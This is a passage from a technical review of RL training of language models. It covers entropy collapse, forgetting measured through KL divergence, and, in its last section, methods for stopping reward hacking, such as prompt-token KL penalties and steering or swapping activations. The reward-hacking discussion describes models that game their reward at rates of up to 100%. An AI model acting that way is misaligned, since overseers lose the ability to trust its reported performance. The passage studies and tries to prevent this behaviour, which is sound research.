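$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Φ is positive and entropy falls when the likelier token's probability is below about 82%, and both signs reverse above that. If a token has a probability of 99%, a push upwards hardly lowers entropy, while an equal push downwards raises it by more, so random pushes increase entropy on average. Language models are this confident at many positions, which fits the rise in entropy that Chen and colleagues saw without clipping.

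The upper clipping limit also lowers entropy, because it blocks some of the random updates that would have made unlikely tokens more probable. Park and colleagues show that with random rewards, clipping is the only effect on entropy proportional to η, so it can outweigh the η² effect even if it applies to few tokens. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, clipping never applied to more than 0.2% of tokens.

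Entropy can fall even when the reward contains no information, so a fall during training is not evidence that the model has learned anything or found a shortcut. Researchers disagree about whether lower entropy improves accuracy by itself. Park and colleagues regard lower entropy as the consistent driver of training with random rewards. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both when entropy rose and when it fell, and saw no clear improvement when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder problems. They argue that concentrating probability helps only if the model's favoured answers are mostly right. This explanation fits the evidence better than Park and colleagues' view, however much contamination contributes to the gains.

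### Entropy on the prompts

Entropy also falls on the prompts, although RLVR puts no loss on them. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems, prompt entropy fell and eventually levelled off. It fell more on AIME 2024 questions than on out-of-domain prompts from IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

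Adding an entropy bonus to the loss kept entropy higher on both prompts and completions. This suggests that both entropies fall largely because the same weights produce them. Tomihari's analysis of shared features offers a possible mechanism, which would most affect text that resembles the training data.

This finding seems to conflict with the rising full-text perplexity that Yan and colleagues reported under spurious rewards. The two can be compared by splitting prompt perplexity into two parts:

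$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = \bar{H}(x) + G(x)$$

The first part is the average entropy over the prompt, which is the surprisal expected under the model's own predictions. G is the average amount by which the surprisal of the actual tokens exceeds that entropy. If entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.60 nats while perplexity rises from 6 to 7, G grows from about 0.04 to 0.35. The model's predictions have become more confident, and its loss is higher when they are wrong, as in the earlier two-token example.

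This shows the two results are compatible, but not that both happen in the same run. Yan and colleagues rewarded wrong answers, whereas Jin and colleagues rewarded right ones, and the "full text" may have included more than the prompt. A single pass over a fixed set of prompts gives both entropy and perplexity, so a developer could easily report G at every checkpoint. G would distinguish a model that has become more confident because it predicts prompts better from one that is merely overconfident.

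Prompt entropy is a poor predictor of which questions a model will get right. A question can be written in predictable language and still be hard to solve. Across the questions of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the rank correlation between prompt entropy and accuracy averaged 0.07 in the Qwen model and 0.21 in the Llama model, and it stayed weak throughout training.

Completion entropy, by contrast, closely tracks the diversity of the model's wording. To measure diversity, Jin and colleagues calculated the share of phrases that were unique among the responses, for each phrase length from one to five tokens, and multiplied the five shares together. The rank correlation between diversity and entropy during training averaged 0.88. Any two measures that both fall over time would correlate strongly, but the average includes a run in which an entropy bonus made entropy rise late in training,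 and diversity followed a similar path in that run.

The figure of 0.07 comes from comparing questions, while 0.88 comes from comparing training steps, so the two don't show that completions are better than prompts for finding errors. Completion entropy may be just as poor as prompt entropy at identifying the questions a model gets wrong.

### Entropy and benchmark scores

Jin and colleagues also compared final entropy with benchmark scores across their trained models. The rank correlations below cover 29 versions of the Qwen model and six of the Llama model. They use average accuracy over 64 samples for every benchmark except IF-Eval, which measures instruction following.

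| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| MATH-500 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | −0.49 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.54 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.83 |

Among the Qwen models, lower entropy was associated with better coding but worse instruction following on IF-Eval. Among the Llama models, lower entropy was associated with better IF-Eval performance, although six models are too few for a precise estimate. Therefore, no single level of entropy can indicate a good model across tasks.

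Even the correlation of −0.89 on coding may arise because the evaluation sampled at temperature 1. Models with high entropy picked unlikely tokens more often, and one bad token can break a program. The model with the highest entropy got 3.6% of its coding samples right, compared with 12.4% for the best model. Testing all the models at a lower temperature would show how much of this difference comes from random sampling rather than ability.

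Jin and colleagues report entropy at the last training step but benchmark scores from the checkpoint that did best on a validation set (AIME 2025 for Qwen). If that checkpoint came well before the end of training, the entropy and the scores come from different models, which could weaken or distort the correlations.

### Narrowing that average accuracy hides

Less varied training data led to a larger fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped the 17,000 training prompts into 1,000 clusters of similar problems and trained only on the largest clusters. The smallest of these training sets had 616 problems from nine clusters. They also trained on random subsets of the same sizes. All these runs used one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

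| Training data | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | Not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| All, about 17,000 problems | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2,538 problems, clustered | 0.087 | 43.3% | 75.1% |
| 2,538 problems, random | 0.104 | 43.2% | 75.3% |
| 616 problems, clustered | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |
| 616 problems, random | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% |

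Training on the 616 clustered problems gave average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks at least as high as training on the full set. But with 64 attempts at each question, the resulting model solved fewer questions than the model trained on the full set, and barely more than the model before training. It had become much more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes, but could solve few new ones. Average accuracy alone would not have revealed this, but the low entropy would have been a warning sign.

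The warning is imprecise, because models trained on 2,538 problems had lower entropy than the model trained on the full dataset but solved slightly more questions in 64 tries. The drop from 74.4% to 69.6% is also less certain than it looks, because about two fifths of it comes from AMC 2023, where 10 percentage points is four questions out of 40. The drop on Minerva is more convincing, because the model solved 14 fewer of the 272 questions. Each row is a single run, so measuring the size of the effect would require repeated runs.

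Training narrowed the Qwen model's range outside mathematics even when entropy on mathematics completions stayed high. Before training, the model satisfied 80.5% of the IF-Eval test within 64 tries. All 29 trained versions did worse, at 61–74%, although their average scores on single attempts went up. The trained version with the highest entropy, 0.884, reached only 62.1%.

### Token entropy and answer entropy

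Token entropy can rise while the model's final answers become less varied. A completion determines its final answer a, so the entropy of whole completions splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(a \mid x) + H(Y \mid a, x)$$

The first is answer entropy, which measures how varied the final answers are. The second measures how varied the completions leading to a given answer are. If the second grows by more than the first shrinks, the model writes more varied text that converges on fewer answers.

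In the run with the higher upper clipping limit, answer entropy probably fell even though token entropy rose. Average accuracy on MATH-500 went from 43.8% to 72.4% during training. Correct completions for a question all have the same answer, apart from differences in notation, so the answers must have become more concentrated unless the wrong ones scattered much more widely. For example, if accuracy on a single question rose from 43.8% to 72.4%, and the wrong answers were spread evenly over eight values both before and after training, answer entropy would fall from 1.85 to 1.16 nats.

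In this example, the concentration is what a developer wants. Answer entropy would fall in the same way if the model converged on one wrong or memorised answer. Token entropy can't distinguish these cases, and might not fall in any of them. In RLVR, measuring answer entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the training program already samples several completions per prompt and extracts their answers to check them.

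### When collapse is harmless

Yu and colleagues propose judging a fall in entropy by what the model has stopped producing. They begin by separating completions that pass the check from those that fail. If p₊ is the share that pass and p₋ the share that fail, then

$$H(Y \mid x) = h(p_+) + p_+\,H(Y \mid \text{pass}) + p_-\,H(Y \mid \text{fail})$$

where h(p₊) is the uncertainty about whether a completion will pass. Average token entropy splits in the same way but without the first term.

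Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B were each trained with six RLVR methods. In all 12 trained models, failed completions had higher token entropy than successful ones. The difference remained in all 12 when failures and successes on the same questions were compared, and it was statistically clear in 10. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because harder questions cause both failure and uncertainty.

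Because of this difference, average entropy can fall without the model losing any variety in its correct solutions. Suppose successful completions have an average entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.5. If training raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, overall entropy falls from 0.38 to 0.26, even if the average within each group stays the same. A developer can check for this without extra compute by logging entropy separately for completions that earn the reward and those that don't.

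Successful completions can also become less varied in harmless ways. A model might settle on one wording for each solution method but continue to use several methods. To look for the loss of methods themselves, Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by strategy, using an automated procedure that they checked against human judgements, and calculated the effective number of strategies:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\big(H(\text{strategy} \mid \text{valid solution})\big)$$

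Two equally common strategies give an N_eff of 2. If one becomes nine times as common as the other, N_eff drops to about 1.4, although the model still uses both.

All the trained models with usable results lost some variety of strategy, but most lost little, keeping between 84% and nearly 100% of the starting model's effective number of strategies. The most extreme case was GTPO, a variant of GRPO, whose token entropy was close to zero by a quarter of the way through training. The 3B model's accuracy on MATH-500, measured by always choosing the most likely token, still rose from 48.6% to 61.0%. However, the share of questions it solved in 64 tries fell from 92.8% to 85.6%, and it kept the fewest strategies of any 3B model.

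Models that kept more strategies generally solved more questions in 64 tries, with rank correlations of 0.81 among six 3B models and 1.00 among five 7B models. Yu and colleagues reasonably call this result exploratory, since they trained only one model family and ran each method once. Most of the spread in the 3B group comes from the GTPO model, and the other five differ by only 2.4 points in the share of questions they solved.

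Collapse is probably harmless if the model will answer each question once and has mainly stopped making mistakes or rewording the same solution. It is more likely to cause harm if users will sample many answers, or if further reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to learn from. Token entropy alone doesn't show whether the model has lost mistakes and rewordings or distinct strategies. Separating entropy by reward requires nothing extra, but identifying strategies requires a judge, and likelihood signals are appealing largely because they don't need one.

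### Remedies for entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning traditionally counters entropy collapse by adding an entropy bonus to the objective. For language models, this bonus is hard to tune. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 stabilised entropy but didn't beat the other methods. A KL penalty towards the reference model also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy.

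Adaptive regularisation applies an entropy bonus only while entropy is below a chosen target. The bonus's coefficient grows a little at each training step below the target and shrinks at each step above it. Jin and colleagues used this method in the run that kept entropy near its starting value. Raising the upper clipping limit is simpler, but it sets no target, so entropy can drift upwards. Cui and colleagues found that the higher limit helped early in training but later became unstable.

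Two methods from Cui and colleagues act on the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov excludes a small random selection of them from the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% with ordinary GRPO to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32B model. Raising the upper clipping limit instead gave 38.8% and 47.2%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an agent, reports that Clip-Cov held entropy to a slow decline, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after earlier attempts had failed.

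Jin and colleagues found less benefit for single answers. With Clip-Cov, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the same average accuracy as with plain GRPO, 45.0%, but solved more questions in 64 tries (75.8% against 71.3%). Choosing tokens by covariance rather than at random kept entropy higher but barely changed average accuracy. When they left out the same share of tokens at random from those with positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.058, compared with 0.209 for Clip-Cov and 0.018 for plain GRPO, and average accuracy was 44.9%.

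Their own method multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight that rises when entropy is above a target and falls when it is below. It kept entropy near the target of 0.2 and had the highest average accuracy of the methods they tested, 45.7%, but its lead over plain GRPO is small given that each method was run only once. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) lists other remedies, including training only on high-entropy tokens.

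In the 17 Qwen runs that Jin and colleagues trained with four updates per batch, final entropy varied by a factor of about 60, from 0.015 to 0.884, while average accuracy in mathematics stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Developers who need only one good answer per question have little reason to aim for a particular entropy.

Controlling entropy also doesn't protect a run from other failures. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH-500 within 400 steps and never recovered. Its completions had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Completion length and the share of completions with a boxed answer are as easy to log as entropy, and in this run the problem was directly visible in both.

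## Forgetting and its link to divergence from the starting model

A model can learn a new task well and still lose abilities that the task doesn't use, which researchers call forgetting. KL divergence from the reference model may predict how much a model forgets. Forgetting may also explain a rise in prompt perplexity that would otherwise suggest a shortcut.

### Scores on other tasks

The most direct way to measure forgetting is to compare a model's scores on other tasks before and after training. This takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate answers for every benchmark, and it covers only the abilities someone thought to test.

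Average scores can also hide the damage. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, on one subject at a time. Average performance on ten other benchmarks stayed roughly flat, but accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell by up to 67% of its starting value. The arithmetic is simple: if nine benchmarks improve by 5% and one falls by 45%, the average change is zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average over only the k worst-affected benchmarks:

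$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{worst } k} \frac{s_b^{\text{after}} - s_b^{\text{before}}}{s_b^{\text{before}}}$$

Here s_b is the score on benchmark b. The lowest of ten noisy changes will usually be below zero even if the model has forgotten nothing, so a small negative Δ₁ is weak evidence of forgetting, but noise can't explain a 67% drop.

A single benchmark score can hide changes in the same way. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer before and after fine-tuning on only 67.2% of the questions. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports hidden losses even within the task being trained. In one run, the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base rose by 10.7 points, a gain of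 28.2 points from some prompts minus a loss of 17.5 from others.

### Loss on general text

A cheaper measure is the rise in loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They found that a formula could predict the loss on pretraining text afterwards, usually to within 1%:

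$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big[(1+Bp)N\big]^{\alpha}} + E$$

N is the model's size, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. With the fitted constants, setting p to 1% divides the middle term by about 4 for scientific papers and by about 28 for mathematics exercises, which resemble the pretraining text much less.

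Some researchers score only the words that state a fact. *When to Review* (2026) found that the perplexity of these words nearly tripled when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went through continued pretraining.

Loss on general text can fail to show that a model has forgotten skills it gained after pretraining. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic news articles. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 49.9% to 24.5% and its instruction-following score from 80.7% to 65.8%, while its score on BBH, a broad reasoning benchmark, fell only from 53.7% to 52.3%. In all four models they tested, the benchmarks that had improved most during post-training tended to lose the most, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.98. A model that moves back towards its pretrained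 state in this way could lose much of its usefulness without getting worse at predicting general text.

### Divergence from the starting model

Another way to measure forgetting is to compare the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original model instead of with the true text. Kalajdzievski used the original model's predicted next token as the target on Wikipedia articles. A changed prediction then counts as forgetting even if the original prediction was wrong. On both fine-tuning datasets, this measure rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell (R² of 0.95 and 0.97), largely regardless of how many parameters were trained.

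KL divergence on the old tasks' prompts has the firmest theoretical link to forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the change in average reward on an old task can't exceed

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum completion length in tokens and the KL is an average per token over text that the old model wrote. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound. In practice these guarantees are very loose. For answers scored 0 or 1 and completions of up to 500 tokens, the formula guarantees a loss of at most 5 percentage points only if the KL is below 0.00001 nats per token. A model can also exceed any such limit harmlessly by rewording its answers.

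The bound also requires prompts from every old task, and nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that forgetting can be predicted without the old tasks' prompts. They found that forward KL between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts forgetting on other tasks regardless of the training method.

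They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they used both SFT and reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with no KL penalty. The SFT solutions for mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the language models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while the SFT models reached the same new-task accuracy only by losing some of their older abilities.

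Comparing possible predictors of forgetting took many more runs, so they built a smaller version of the experiment. A three-layer network first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd digit, and measured how well it still recognised the clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each predictor explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

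| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Changes in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Changes in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The fit for forward KL was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Forward KL's advantage over reverse KL is small and was measured in the miniature network, so it may not hold for language models.

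Changing the training labels gives better evidence than any of these fits. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated labels that were always correct but stayed as close as possible to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Only the labels differed from ordinary SFT, so whatever protects against forgetting in reinforcement learning is also available to SFT.

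### Why on-policy training might forget less

Training is on-policy when the model learns from samples it has just generated. Suppose the miniature network, shown a 4, assigns 30% to "4", 10% to "0" and 60% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards either even answer when the network samples it, and in the ideal case scales both up in proportion, to 75% for "4" and 25% for "0". SFT with "0" as the label for every even digit moves all the probability to "0". Both networks now always answer correctly, but the reverse KL from the starting point is 0.92 nats after reinforcement learning and 2.30 nats after SFT.

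The always-correct distribution closest to the starting model keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers. Its reverse KL from the starting model is −log p(S), where p(S) is the starting model's probability of answering correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that simple reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution the model can represent, but the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

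The proof concerns reverse KL, whereas the proposed law uses forward KL, so the proof supports the law only indirectly. Forward KL would be infinite for a model that never gives the wrong answers the starting model sometimes gave. Forward KL therefore rises partly because the model has stopped making mistakes.

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and also penalises wrong answers. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training losses on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that trained only on correct samples caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the samples therefore affected forgetting more than the penalties did.

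### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, mainly because it uses on-policy data, but they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their SFT completions came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In "Self-SFT", the completions were correct answers that the model being trained had written beforehand.

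For the two smallest models, each cell below gives the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the forward KL on the new task.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9; 52.4 | 26.2; 61.1 | 1.6; 2.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0; 25.0 | 6.2; 47.8 | 0.6; 1.5 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6; 39.3 | 28.9; 48.4 | 0.3; 4.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0; 3.0 | 11.9; 9.2 | 0.5; 0.4 |
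| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3; 796.7 | 24.2; 1254.7 | −0.6; 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5; 896.1 | 29.5; 846.6 | 0.9; 34.9 |

The Pearson correlation between KL and forgetting across models, methods and datasets is 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. This isn't strictly comparable with the 71% in *RL's Razor*, because a curve would fit at least as well as a line, but the gap is large.

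The weak overall correlation between KL and forgetting probably comes largely from pooling different tasks. KL values in the hundreds are far too large to be averages per token, so they are presumably sums over whole completions, which grow with length. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing, while Qwen had a KL of only 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. The correlation rises to about 0.8 if we use the logarithm of KL and compare each run only with the other two in its row.

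Even that figure overstates how well KL predicts forgetting, because it mostly reflects the difference between GRPO and the other two methods. GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. Between SFT and Self-SFT, the method with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. Some of these reversals may be noise, since each KL estimate used only 100 examples. Still, a developer already knows whether a run used SFT or reinforcement learning, and would want to use KL to rank runs that used similar methods.

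Two runs with equal KL can also have changed the model in different ways. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the model was confident of one continuation and the SFT data contained another. Leaving those tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. KL averaged over all tokens can't distinguish a few reversals of confident predictions from many harmless changes of wording.

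The Self-SFT results also fit poorly with the theory behind *RL's Razor*. Correct samples from the starting model are, by definition, samples from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so training on them should cause little forgetting. But Llama lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, probably because the model trained for two epochs on at most five responses per prompt and learned those particular responses instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the model write new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting.

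The usual KL penalty doesn't seem to explain the advantage of reinforcement learning either. Removing the penalty made little difference in most of these experiments, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same on image tasks.

### Later tests

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the law most directly. They fine-tuned two models on news and biomedical text with six methods each, none of which was reinforcement learning, and correlated KL on the training domain with declines in mathematics and instruction following. On the news data, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical data, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation was computed from six runs, and none of the eight is statistically distinguishable from zero. The results give no support for using KL to choose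 between varieties of SFT, but they don't refute the law either.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a counterexample in which a Qwen model had a larger KL after reinforcement learning than after SFT but retained more of its earlier abilities. They measured KL on the old tasks, where the theoretical link is strongest. However, the evidence comes from one model, the paper omits the KL values, and the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the two runs weren't independent. By contrast, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL per token from the starting model grew.

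Researchers disagree about how well reinforcement learning protects old abilities. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained models on a sequence of tasks and found that accuracy on ScienceQA, one of those tasks, fell from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO and from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT. Luo and colleagues argue that such benchmarks were old enough for pretraining to have covered them, which makes the abilities easy to retain. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five newer tasks in turn. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, average accuracy fell from 70.1%, measured just after training on each task, to 55.9% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

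Luo and colleagues conclude that KL on the new task can stand in for KL on old tasks only when the tasks' prompts are similar. Kumar and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since GRPO with a KL penalty on the training prompts still lost 36% on one benchmark. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy training prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA. Text-only models may be less vulnerable, because Kumar and colleagues saw much less forgetting in the four they tested.

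Evidence on how model size affects forgetting is mixed. Bethune and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models, while *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that forgetting seemed to get worse between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters under LoRA. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off between learning and forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The correlations between KL and forgetting come from models of at most 8 billion parameters, so whether they hold in the largest models is unknown. For now, KL on the new task is most useful for comparing runs on the same model and task, and no fixed threshold is likely to work across tasks.

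### Separating forgetting from a shortcut

The KL measurements above leave out prompt perplexity, which directly measures how well the model predicts text it didn't generate. A rise in prompt perplexity can therefore reflect forgetting instead of a shortcut. Forgetting could explain why full-text perplexity rose under spurious rewards even in Llama and OLMo.

A developer can separate the two by scoring three sets of fixed texts at every checkpoint: the training prompts, prompts of the same kind left out of training, and unrelated text such as encyclopedia articles. Let d be the rise in mean surprise per token since the start of training. The rise on the training prompts then splits into three parts:

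$$d_{\text{train}} = d_{\text{unrelated}} + (d_{\text{held-out}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}) + (d_{\text{train}} - d_{\text{held-out}})$$

The rise in surprise on the training prompts can be split into general forgetting, drift on this kind of prompt, and changes specific to the prompts used in training. If surprise rises by 0.20 nats on the training prompts, 0.18 on held-out prompts of the same kind, and 0.15 on unrelated text, general forgetting accounts for three quarters of the rise on the training prompts. If the figures are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.04 instead, three quarters of that rise is specific to the training prompts and needs another explanation.

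To investigate contamination, a developer can replace the training prompts with the suspect benchmark, but the held-out questions must be too new to have appeared in the pretraining data. A memorised question starts with a very low perplexity, so its perplexity has more room to rise. If it rises from 1.5 to 3 while that of a new question rises from 8 to 9, the increases are 0.69 and 0.12 nats. The larger increase may only mean that the model is forgetting the old question's exact wording, which is the opposite of relying on memory. A fourth set of memorised but unrelated texts, such as famous speeches and software licences, would show whether verbatim memory is fading in general.

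Some evidence links drift on unrelated text to the loss of abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, at comparable accuracy on the new task. If perplexity follows the same pattern, general forgetting should explain less of a rise in prompt perplexity after RLVR than after SFT.

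Kumar and colleagues directly penalised drift in the model's next-token predictions, measured on sequences of random tokens that have no connection to any particular ability. Across nine combinations of model size and subject, the largest drop in any benchmark score ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%, while every other method they ran on all nine had at least one drop of 36% or more. The penalty may work by limiting changes to the weights in general, so this doesn't prove that perplexity on natural text would have predicted the forgetting.

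The control takes little compute. It scores three sets of 300 texts, at 200 tokens each, for a total of 180,000 tokens per checkpoint. Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs sampled 512 completions at a time, which is about the same number of tokens if completions average 350 tokens. Scoring existing text also takes less time than generating it.

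## Holding prompt predictions fixed to prevent reward hacking

If a model assigns less and less probability to prompts while it is learning to hack its reward, the drop may have helped cause the hacking, or long training may have caused both. Researchers can test whether the drop contributes by preventing it and checking whether the hacking stops.

### A KL penalty on prompt tokens

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, an abstract from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes such a test. It adds one term to the reinforcement learning loss, a KL penalty that compares the trained model's next-token predictions with the reference model's at each position in the prompt. Averaged over a prompt of n tokens, the loss is

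$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one leaves completions free. No full paper appears to be public. The abstract doesn't name the models or tasks, or give the value of λ or the direction of the KL divergence, so the direction in the formula is a guess.

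On three tasks, the penalty kept hack rates under 3%, while standard training led to rates of up to 100%. True accuracy stayed the same or improved, with no change to the reward. The accuracy result is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the baseline. Matching a model trained with a sound reward would be more impressive than matching one that hacks every problem, since the latter may solve few problems and its accuracy could be easy to match.

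The penalty should add little compute. Prompts are fixed text, so the KL at each position can be computed exactly by summing over the vocabulary, without sampling. One pass of each model over a prompt is also enough for all the completions that GRPO samples for it.

A KL penalty that holds these predictions nearly fixed can still let prompt perplexity rise noticeably at a few unlikely tokens. Suppose the reference model gives the actual next token a probability of 1%, and training halves this to 0.5% while the other tokens' probabilities rise proportionally. The token's surprisal rises by 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats.

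The abstract attributes the effect to how the model represents the task. On this view, learning to hack changes the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the penalty blocks that change. But the penalty acts on next-token predictions, and different internal representations can give the same predictions. The penalty also acts on weights that the model uses for other tasks. Kumar and colleagues protected unrelated abilities by penalising drift on random tokens, so a penalty on one kind of text can restrain a model much more widely. The abstract doesn't mention a control that applies the penalty to random tokens instead of the prompt. If that prevented hacking equally well, there would be little reason to think that the prompt was special.

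### Steering and swapping prompt activations

The abstract also describes two experiments on activations. The first used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering on the prompt "Pareto-dominates" steering on the response, meaning it offers better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy. In the second, swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it.

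A simple alternative explanation for the steering result is that steering on the response damages the model's reasoning, whether or not the model hacks, by interfering with its computation at every token it writes. Steering on the prompt affects computation at later positions only through the information those positions take from the prompt.

Swapping is better evidence because it uses activations that a real model produced. But some transfer is unsurprising, because the prompt affects the completion only through the activations at prompt positions. Swapping them could therefore transfer many learned behaviours besides hacking. It would help to know how much of the hacking each swap transferred, and whether a harmless habit learned in the same training, such as an answer format, transferred equally well.

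Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report figures from a similar experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of reward hacking, then restored the original model's activations at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, one layer at a time. These tokens come just before the completion, so they belong to the prompt. Restoring layer 16 lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%, while restoring early or late layers did not change it. Prompt activations therefore carried a substantial part of the learned behaviour, although nearly two thirds of the hacking remained when only layer 16 was restored.

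During training, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) scores each completion by how strongly the activations at the last prompt token align with a direction associated with hacking, then lowers the reward signal for completions with above-average scores. A language model processes text from left to right, so completions of the same prompt have the same activations at that token. The score can therefore separate completions only if their prompts differ, perhaps because each prompt includes earlier steps of a longer task.

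### When a KL penalty on completions fails

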